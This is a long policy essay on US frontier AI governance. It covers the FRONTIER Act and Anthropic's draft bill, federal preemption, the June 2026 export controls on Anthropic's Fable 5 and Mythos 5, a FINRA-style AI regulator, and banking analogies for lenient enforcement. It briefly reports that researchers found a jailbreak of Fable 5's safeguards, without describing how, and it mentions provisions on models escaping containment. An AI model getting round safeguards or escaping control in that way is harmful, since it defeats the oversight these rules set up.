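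That argument is a weaker defence of the rules for evaluators. Under the draft, they would certify themselves, without a federal licence or minimum standards, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in other areas. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

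*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a third proposal, a duty of care that Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in the Senate. Developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block unsafe models, and a company would have to go to federal court to challenge the decision, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court. The bill was meant for the most advanced models, but the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power officials would have.

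### Three companies and four size tests

The three companies in this table are invented. Alder is an established leader, Birch is a well-funded laboratory with few customers, and Cedar is a profitable company that trains its models efficiently. All their revenue comes from AI.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^27 operations | 3 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Revenue last year | $30 billion | $40 million | $700 million |
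| AI development spending last year | $25 billion | $1.5 billion | $600 million |
| Revenue over 36 months | $45 billion | $60 million | $1.2 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $45 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| **California's SB 53** | Heaviest duties | Basic duties | Not covered |
| **FRONTIER Act** | Very large | Large | Not covered |
| **Anthropic's June framework** | Covered | Covered | Covered |
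| **Ball and Ramakrishnan's example** | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

All four tests cover Alder, which has no practical way to avoid them. The tests give different results for Birch and Cedar because they treat revenue, spending and compute differently. California's revenue test exempts Birch from the state's heaviest duties, although Birch trains larger models than Cedar and spends more than twice as much. Cedar meets only Anthropic's lower compute threshold, so the other three tests would not cover its model even if it turned out to be dangerous.

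Birch could leave the middle tier of the FRONTIER Act by putting off a $12 million contract, which would reduce its revenue over 36 months to $48 million, just under the limit. Because the bill's higher tiers require both revenue and spending, a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or pay for an audit. It also wouldn't have to publish model reports if it kept its models for internal use. The emergency powers and the duty to report incidents would still apply. Anthropic's framework avoids this gap by requiring either revenue or spending.

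A company could also stay below the threshold by timing its sales. California looks at revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company heading for $510 million could move $15 million of sales from December to January and stay out of the upper tier for another year. Large banks reduce their derivatives in December for much the same reason. Moving sales would help less under the FRONTIER Act, which recalculates a 36-month total on the first day of every month.

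Cedar could keep its training runs below 10^26 operations and improve its models in ways that the law doesn't count, such as letting them use more computing time on each answer or generating better training data with another model. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, but its definition doesn't mention generating artificial data, which the EU includes.

A company should not be able to get under the bill's size threshold by splitting up, because the bill adds together the figures of affiliates. However, it defines affiliates only by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, might leave out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court would probably reject a reading that defeats the threshold's purpose, and Congress could easily fix the wording, but a company near the threshold would have a reason to try the argument.

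### Preemption as an exchange

Each federal proposal asks the largest developers to accept duties and offers them relief from state laws on the same subjects. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino described this trade in a statement defending the company's draft, which Mowshowitz reproduces, and said it should produce a national policy that is "generally stronger and broader" than individual states can achieve.

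Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, Alder would accept a licensed verifier and the risk of emergency orders. In return, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary says this clause is aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois, although the word "new" could be read to spare laws already in force. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for businesses that use AI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue for penalties.

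Preempting current state laws would do little for a company that earns their maximum penalty in less than an hour. The larger benefit would be protection from future state laws. Hashim says stronger ones are imminent, and a single national rule would also spare developers from following 50 legislatures. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which lobbies for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 depends on its own assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI.

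Exchanging relief from state laws for federal duties can go wrong if the relief is firm and the duties are vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this problem in a framework OpenAI proposed in June, which specifies preemption far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that the federal rules would need. Anthropic's draft has a similar imbalance. It would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Yet the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, and only Congress could strengthen the rules.

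Banking shows the risk of federal officials overriding state laws. In 2004, after states had passed laws against abusive mortgages, the Comptroller of the Currency exempted national banks from many of them without putting an equally strict federal rule in their place. After the mortgage crisis, Congress made it harder for the Comptroller to override state consumer laws. Defenders of the exemption point out that it was far from the only cause of the crisis, since lenders without a national charter made many of the worst loans, but it did remove protections that were later needed.

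The relief on offer has shrunk since 2025.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Do stricter state safety laws survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | State AI laws in general | No |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No |
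| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, details unpublished | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Similar to the FRONTIER Act, plus state power to suspend models | No, though Anthropic has promised changes |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws that protect people less than the federal one | Yes |

The Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That November, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose another federal ban, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported that the June draft of the act would not override the state frontier laws, but DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), thought it could. DLA Piper's reading fits the text better, because the draft barred states from enforcing any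 law "specifically regulating the development of any AI model". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected to even a short freeze, saying that "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

Anthropic has since conceded that its draft bill's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the revised bill would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down its models.

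Trahan's revision, a new FRONTIER Act that she outlined on 19 November, goes further and would let more protective state laws stand. The outline leaves open who decides which law is more protective, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Suppose federal law gave companies seven days to report any loss of control over a model, and a state gave them three days but counted only incidents that caused injury. Neither law would be clearly more protective. Unless Congress named an agency to compare them, the courts would probably have to, and developers could litigate the question.

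### What the November 2026 elections change

The Democrats' new majorities are at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan may now advance her revision without Obernolte, who had not signed on to it. The revision would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement, and would widen incident reporting.

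Democrats have enough seats to pass a stricter bill through the House but not to enact one alone. Ending debate on an ordinary bill in the Senate takes 60 votes, and they are four short. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

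Democrats could offer preemption to win those votes. A federal minimum gives companies much less than the original bill did, because they would still face every stricter state law. Cimino noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any bill that doesn't constrain regulation at the state or federal level. Trahan may lose Republicans and part of the industry if she keeps the federal minimum, but giving it up may lose her Democrats who think the public would get too little in return. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

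Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments.

Deadlock in Washington would therefore leave the largest developers with more state duties, which gives them a reason to accept a federal bill they would have resisted in 2025. Some of the pressure comes from Republican-led Utah. Fiefia's bill there used nearly the same size tests as California's and passed a House committee without opposition, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).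 He plans to bring it back next session, when he will be a state senator, having beaten a Republican incumbent in the June primary.

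## How the US executive branch has dealt with the largest AI developers

While Congress argued over a frontier AI law, the executive branch acted under powers it already had. Since January 2025 President Trump's administration has dropped federal AI rules, opposed state ones and promised not to hold the industry back. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models and delayed OpenAI's next release, although no statute requires developers to get federal approval for AI models.

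### Fewer federal rules and a campaign against state ones

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In May 2025, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department said it would also rescind a Biden rule on AI exports, arguing that the rule would have stifled innovation.

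On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill overriding state AI laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

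A president cannot cancel a state law, so the order's effect depends on judges, Congress and how much each state wants the federal money. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors. But in Utah, a frontier AI bill died after the White House objected.

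AP reports that Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the AI industry because he considers it vital to global competition and a driver of the stock market. The second reason reflects the economy's dependence on AI companies, and officials protected large banks because of the same kind of dependence.

### A voluntary testing scheme

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

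These arrangements are voluntary. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order was still contested. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

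### The licence requirement for Anthropic

Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence anyway. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, then found a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

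On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the two models. It could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody, and the export rule in effect removed them from the American market too.

The order was an "is-informed letter", in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies that sell to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for this one. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the department's own regulations let it require a licence when a product might reach military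 intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considers the use of these powers unprecedented in several ways. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although the model stays on a US server and only its answers go abroad. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that such use was not an export, and a bill in Congress would give it the power to regulate remote access. The second ground is about particular countries, yet the order covered all foreign nationals worldwide.

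An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because the controls ended within three weeks, the court may decide it has nothing left to rule on. The department could then make the same legal argument next time.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. The administration said Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws. It later tested several weaker models and reported that all of them could reproduce the one working attack Fable 5 had produced. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which side was right. If Anthropic was right,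 the order removed one model while others equally useful to attackers stayed on sale.

### How the restriction ended

The government and Anthropic negotiated daily, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The approved organisations run and defend critical infrastructure, and their dependence on the model is a likely reason it came back before the less dangerous one, though Lutnick's letter also cited progress on safeguards.

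On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

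Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's part of the deal in more detail. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. It promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power set aside for government research.

The government still had influence after the legal control ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other organisations could have Mythos 5. On 9 July Quartz (2026) reported that only a narrow set of American organisations had it.

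### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 models only to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government has asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities.

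OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 under restrictions. On 26 June it gave access to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration approved a general release, which began on 9 July.

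| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| Form of the restriction | Licence requirement under export law | Request from the White House |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Restricted access | 12 to 30 June | 26 June to 9 July |
| How it ended | Anthropic improved a safeguard and made promises about future models | Officials finished their review |
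| Could officials act again? | Yes, Lutnick said so | Yes, by asking again |

Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February. The government treated OpenAI similarly two weeks later, which makes that less likely. But OpenAI received a request and had time to plan for it, while Anthropic got a binding order that took effect immediately. OpenAI may also have found the request hard to refuse after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

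### What the government made public

The Commerce Department did not publish its original order or explain its reasons. The public knows the terms mainly from the companies' statements and letters that reporters saw. Secrecy about a jailbreak makes sense because a detailed description might help attackers, but that doesn't explain why the department withheld its legal reasoning. Just Security suggested that the department could publish guidance on the type of threat, the steps a company would have to take, and whether other models were likely to face the same treatment.

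The voluntary testing scheme is also secret. On 4 August the White House took OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others through its framework for evaluating models but would not publish it, according to Fortune (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Developers that haven't seen the framework can't plan for it, and Congress and the public can't judge whether officials apply it equally.

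### The September accord and the FTC inquiry

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to internal controls, a board committee, and internal and external auditors to assess safety. Trump, who favours what he calls "self-policing", described the accord as morally binding. It has no legal force, so a company that ignores it faces bad publicity and the president's displeasure, but no legal penalty.

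The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, might be able to punish AI developers for some broken promises. Since the mid-1990s it has policed technology companies using its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer advertised that outside auditors had checked its models when they hadn't, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. It would have much more trouble acting against a company that skipped the audit and made no claims about it.

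On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories, but it had not announced charges against any of them. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, which would give officials information the accord doesn't provide. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can obtain an order and then seek heavy penalties if the company violates it. Facebook, now Meta, paid $5 billion in 2019, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating a 2012 privacy order.

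The FTC sent OpenAI a long demand for information in July 2023 as part of an inquiry, but two years later it had not brought a case. Outsiders can't tell whether it found no violation or chose not to pursue one.

### An industry-run regulator modelled on FINRA

Several people have proposed replacing these improvised methods with a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities. Those that deal with the public must join. FINRA writes rules, examines its members and fines or expels those that break them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of its rules and hears appeals.

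Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate, proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google published one in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded body with federal supervision and said he wanted it working by the end of the year. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator answerable to the SEC, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, tells this history and sets out his own design:

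- Every developer of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations would have to join.
- Technical staff would draft the rules, and separate enforcement staff would test models and audit companies. A model would have to pass before a company could use it, even internally.
- Members outside the industry would hold a majority of two or three seats on the board.
- A government agency would approve the rules. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency could impose its own.
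- A fee on computing providers would pay for it all.

The fee would spread the cost beyond the developers, so the regulator would depend less on any one of them. Thomas also thinks a private body could pay engineers the roughly $1 million a year they can earn elsewhere, which Congress doesn't allow for civil servants. He adds that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, and would find a private board harder to control.

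FINRA's record is only somewhat reassuring. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, about 6% of the firm's revenue the year before, partly over system failures that locked customers out of their accounts. But in 2009 a committee of its own board found that examiners had missed chances to stop Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud, despite credible warnings from several people. The campaign group Better Markets, quoted by Ramzanali and Lenhart, sees "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC overseeing it, and expects an AI equivalent without a government agency above it to do worse. Better Markets usually favours stricter rules, but the Stanford case supports its doubts.

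The number of members could matter even more. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel most of them without much effect on the market, while an AI body might have five to ten members. Thomas expects rivals to want one another scrutinised, which is plausible when one company's models are clearly riskier. It is less likely when a strict precedent would hurt all of them, or when the companies own shares in one another or sell one another computing, as some do. An outside majority on the board would help with votes, but the board would still depend on the companies for information.

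*AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the heads of the three leading laboratories agree that outsiders should test frontier models before release. Amodei wants a federal agency, modeled on the aviation regulator, that can block a release. Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Compulsory membership and binding rules would need an act of Congress, and Congress has not passed one. In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed the plan among ideas under discussion.

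### Presidential regulation and its alternatives

The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this way of governing "presidential regulation" and, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's summary, argue that it is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or an ordinary agency rule.

The June restrictions fit the complaint about accountability. Lutnick's department could impose them without a vote or a hearing, while MetLife got both, along with written reasons and a court's review of its designation. The 2018 export law also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules on public comment and court review, so a company that sues has fewer arguments than MetLife had. The Civitas Institute, a conservative think tank, goes further and argues that the president has no legal basis for vetting models before release.

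The executive branch's requirements have also been unstable. Biden's reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. After a period without any such duty, the licence requirement of June 2026 lasted 18 days. By comparison, Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold for bank supervision lasted eight years, and Congress had to vote in public to raise it. However, statutes can make mistakes hard to correct, and the EU's fixed compute threshold already covers models that are no longer among the most advanced.

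Flexibility has advantages when the technology changes this fast. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5's release, and no pending bill would have helped it that week. Officials could reverse the decision quickly once they were satisfied, whereas a bad statute might have kept the model off the market for a year. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, warns that overly strict rules may push development into countries with less oversight. The think tank AEI is concerned about the cost to start-ups of approval before release. The administration largely spared them that cost by acting against only two very capable systems.

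These are good arguments for letting officials act quickly, but not for withholding their reasons or denying a hearing afterwards. A law could allow an emergency order on the first day and require an explanation within weeks, much as the FRONTIER Act would. On the day it received the order, Anthropic asked for a transparent process set by statute. OpenAI, which complied voluntarily, wrote that it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default (OpenAI). Both companies benefit from fewer surprises, so their support for a statute doesn't prove that they would accept a strict one.

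### How private bargains with banks compare

Officials have often dealt with large banks in the same way, by using or threatening a strong power and withdrawing it once the bank agreed to terms. On 13 October 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the heads of nine large banks to Washington and pressed them to accept $125 billion of government capital, and all nine agreed that day. Several repaid the money the following June, once supervisors allowed it, which freed them from the limits on executive pay that came with it. Regulators also limited Wells Fargo's expansion over its failed resolution plan, then lifted the limits after four months.

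The government's bargains with banks had more legal backing than its dealings with AI developers. Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescue fund ten days before Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson's meeting with the banks, and created an inspector general to audit it. Bank supervisors still make private agreements, known as memoranda of understanding, but since 1989 they have had to publish most formal enforcement orders. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic was as binding as a formal enforcement order, but it was kept private, like a memorandum.

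Supervisors also stay after a bank has settled. When the limits on Wells Fargo ended, the resident examiners remained and could check whether the bank was keeping its promises. Checking Anthropic's promises depends on the company's own reports and on the access it gives CAISI, which cannot make a developer hand over a model. Lutnick can threaten to restore the controls, but he would first have to notice a breach and then cut off customers again.

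The government may also become a shareholder in OpenAI. Altman confirmed in July that the company was still discussing a possible government stake with the administration. In 1984 and 2008 the FDIC and the Treasury took shares in troubled banks in return for money or guarantees, but OpenAI was raising money easily and didn't need a rescue. If the government held shares, it would lose money whenever its own officials delayed one of the company's models.

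## Why importance can lead to strict rules, lenient enforcement or both

Economists have a general explanation for why a government might write strict rules for an important firm and then hesitate to punish it. Officials write the rules before anything has gone wrong, when strictness does little harm. They decide on sanctions later, when closing or suspending the firm would hurt people who did nothing wrong. A threat that was sensible to make can therefore become too harmful to carry out, and a firm that foresees this has less reason to fear it.

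### Threats that officials would rather not carry out

The classic statement is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which uses houses on a flood plain as an example. Suppose it would be best if nobody built there, but once houses exist, dams are worth their cost. The government announces that it will never build dams. People who expect it to change its mind build houses anyway, and the government then builds the dams. A ban on construction works better because it applies before there are houses to protect.

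The officials in Kydland and Prescott's example consider all the future effects of each decision, but they take the houses as given and ignore that people built them because of how they expected officials to behave. Governments can sometimes keep their commitments, as they do with patents. Once somebody has invented a product, the public would gain if everybody could make it, yet few people propose cancelling the patent, because that would discourage future inventors.

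Mailath and Mester (1994), in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, studied a regulator who must decide whether to close a risky bank. The lecture notes in the University of Copenhagen's *Economics of Banking* (2023) describe their model, in which the bank invests its deposits twice and the regulator can close it after seeing the first choice. In an invented example, a bank has $100 million of deposits. A safe loan earns $10 million. A risky loan earns $30 million four times out of five and otherwise loses everything, so it earns less on average. If the bank makes the risky loan and stays open, it will make another risky loan.

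If the regulator closes the bank now, it expects to cover $20 million of losses and must also pay for closure. If it waits, it expects to cover $30.4 million of losses on the two loans and has a 36% chance of also having to pay for closure. When closure costs $10 million, the expected total is $30 million for closing now and $34 million for waiting, so the regulator closes the bank. When closure costs $25 million, the totals are $45 million and about $39 million, so the regulator leaves the bank open. The bank is equally reckless in both cases, and the regulator is lenient in the second only because closure is more expensive.

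### One regulator and two AI companies

The same reasoning can produce stricter rules as well as weaker enforcement. For example, a hypothetical regulator suspends a company's AI model only if the expected harm avoided exceeds what the model's users would lose. The amounts in the table are invented.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the model causes a disaster | 50 | 200 |
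| Probability of a disaster | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm that suspension avoids | 5 | 20 |
| Users' losses from suspension | 2 | 30 |
| Does the regulator suspend? | Yes | No |
| Expected harm that an earlier rule removes | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cost of the rule | 6 | 6 |
| Does the regulator impose the rule? | No | Yes |

The rule, which might require outside testing before release, halves the probability of a disaster. It is worth its cost only at the large company, so that company faces a stricter rule than its small competitor but a weaker threat of suspension.

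This result depends on users' losses from a suspension growing faster than expected harm as a company gets bigger. Here the large company could do four times as much harm as the small one, but its users would lose 15 times as much. If their losses had grown only fourfold, to 8, the regulator would suspend both companies. If the rule's fixed cost were 24, the rule would not be worth imposing on either company. A real regulator would have to guess all these numbers, and it would suspend the large company if it thought the probability of a disaster was above 0.15.

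The table leaves out deterrence. Suppose the large company could spend 5 on safeguards that cut the probability to 0.02, and that a suspension would cost it 10 in profit. If it were sure that the regulator would suspend an unsafe model, it would buy the safeguards. The total cost would then be 9, which is 5 for the safeguards plus 4 in remaining expected harm. If it expects leniency, it won't buy them, and the expected harm stays at 20. The regulator would like to promise a suspension, but once people rely on the unsafe model, suspending it costs 30 and avoids only 20 in expected harm.

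Lawmakers can make the threat of suspension more believable by reducing users' losses. If users lost 15 by switching to another model, the regulator would suspend the large company. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 fits this explanation, because few customers can have depended on models that had been out for three days.

Lawmakers can also require officials to act. According to *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation*, Congress introduced prompt corrective action, the capital rules that force supervisors to deal with weak banks, to make it harder for regulators to ignore a bank's decline. But *Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions* notes that the 1991 law that created these rules leaves regulators much discretion over how to resolve troubled banks.

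*Bank Capital Forbearance* (2019) uses a model to explain why the number of interventions is a poor measure of strictness. When intervention is costly for supervisors, banks have less reason to fix their own problems, so more of them get into trouble. Supervisors then intervene more often but also forbear more. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, had many open supervisory findings but did not change course in time.

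### Safety in a crowd

A small firm may also benefit from leniency if enough similar firms would fail with it. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, point out that when one bank fails, a healthy competitor can buy it. When many fail together, the survivors have too little money to buy them all, and rescuing them costs the government less than selling them to outsiders who would run them badly. Small banks therefore have a reason to make the same bets as large ones. As evidence, they cite research that found regional banks had followed 24 large ones in lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982 to 1984.

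Refusing all rescues would discourage this copying, but Acharya and Yorulmazer think nobody would believe a promise to do so in a widespread crisis. The government could instead take most of the shares in any bank it rescued, though owners left with a very small share would have little reason to run the bank well.

Farhi and Tirole reach a similar result in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012) for cuts in interest rates, which help every borrower and distort the whole economy. Suppose a cut costs society 50 units however many banks it saves, and each troubled bank that goes without help costs the economy 10. The central bank then leaves rates alone if three banks are in trouble, but cuts them if eight are. A bank that stays cautious while most others take risks therefore gives up profits to protect itself from a crisis in which the central bank would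 have cut rates anyway.

Breaking up large banks achieves nothing in their model, because splitting eight risky banks into 16 smaller ones leaves the total risk unchanged. They propose limiting short-term debt instead. If regulation is expensive, they would apply it only to the institutions that authorities are most tempted to rescue. This is the best theoretical case for heavier rules on important firms, because it justifies strict rules now by the likelihood of leniency later.

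AI developers buy from, invest in and depend on many of the same companies, so one shock could hit several of them together. But Acharya and Yorulmazer assume that outsiders run a failed firm's assets badly. Cloud providers already run several developers' models for their own customers, which should make rescuing the developers less tempting.

### HSBC and the reluctance to prosecute

The British bank HSBC admitted serious crimes in December 2012 but was not convicted of any. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through its American subsidiary. The subsidiary had given Mexico its lowest risk rating and failed to monitor more than $670 billion of wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank. HSBC also moved about $660 million in breach of American sanctions, in part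 by removing countries' names from payment messages.

Prosecutors filed four felony charges against HSBC but agreed to suspend them for five years if the bank reformed. HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties, which together came to about five weeks of its pre-tax profit that year. It also accepted an independent monitor, replaced almost all of its senior management and took back bonuses from its most senior anti-money-laundering officers. The Justice Department had the charges dismissed in 2017.

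HSBC therefore faced heavy financial penalties and supervision, but not the conviction that prosecutors feared would make it lose its American licence. On 6 March 2013 Senator Chuck Grassley raised the case with Attorney General Eric Holder. American Banker's *AG Holder Confirms Some Banks Too Big to Jail* reported Holder's reply that the size of some institutions had "made it difficult for us to prosecute" them in some cases. In May he retreated, telling lawmakers that no bank was above the law (Breslow (2013), in *Eric Holder Backtracks Remarks on "Too Big to Jail"*).

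Holder usually explained the lack of prosecutions after the financial crisis by saying his department didn't have the evidence. That could be true of many mortgage cases, but it doesn't explain HSBC, which accepted responsibility for its conduct. Career prosecutors had wanted to charge the bank, according to a congressional report described in The Intercept's *Eric Holder's Longtime Excuse for Not Prosecuting Banks Just Crashed and Burned* (2016). OCCRP's *United States* (2016) reports that British officials had also warned Washington that criminal proceedings could cause a "financial calamity".

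That report, the House Financial Services Committee's *Too Big to Jail* (2016), calls for some caution. Republican staff wrote it about a Democratic administration, and the committee never adopted it. But it relies partly on internal documents, and Holder's own 2013 testimony supports its main point.

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, tested the idea on a larger set of cases for his 2014 book, also called *Too Big to Jail*. He counted 255 agreements between 2001 and 2012 in which federal prosecutors deferred or dropped charges against a company in return for payments and reforms. Many of these companies were large and publicly traded. Far more companies were convicted, and those were mostly small. In later work covering 2001 to 2014, he found that prosecutors had charged individual employees in only about a third of the cases with such agreements.

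In Garrett's data, large companies often get a different kind of punishment. One possible reason is fear of economic damage. Many prosecutors remembered Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed around the time of its conviction in 2002, with the loss of thousands of jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Another possible reason is that a large company can afford to investigate itself, hand over evidence and pay for a new compliance department, all of which prosecutors reward.

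The practice changed after Holder's testimony. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014, and in May 2015 the parent companies of Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and the Royal Bank of Scotland pleaded guilty over currency trading. Regulators let them keep their main licences. Prosecutors had found that they could convict a large bank if other officials agreed beforehand not to close it. In the two-company example, such an agreement removes most of the users' losses, but it also removes much of the threat, because a convicted company that keeps its business mainly faces a fine and a criminal record.

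### Strict laws after a crisis, and their erosion

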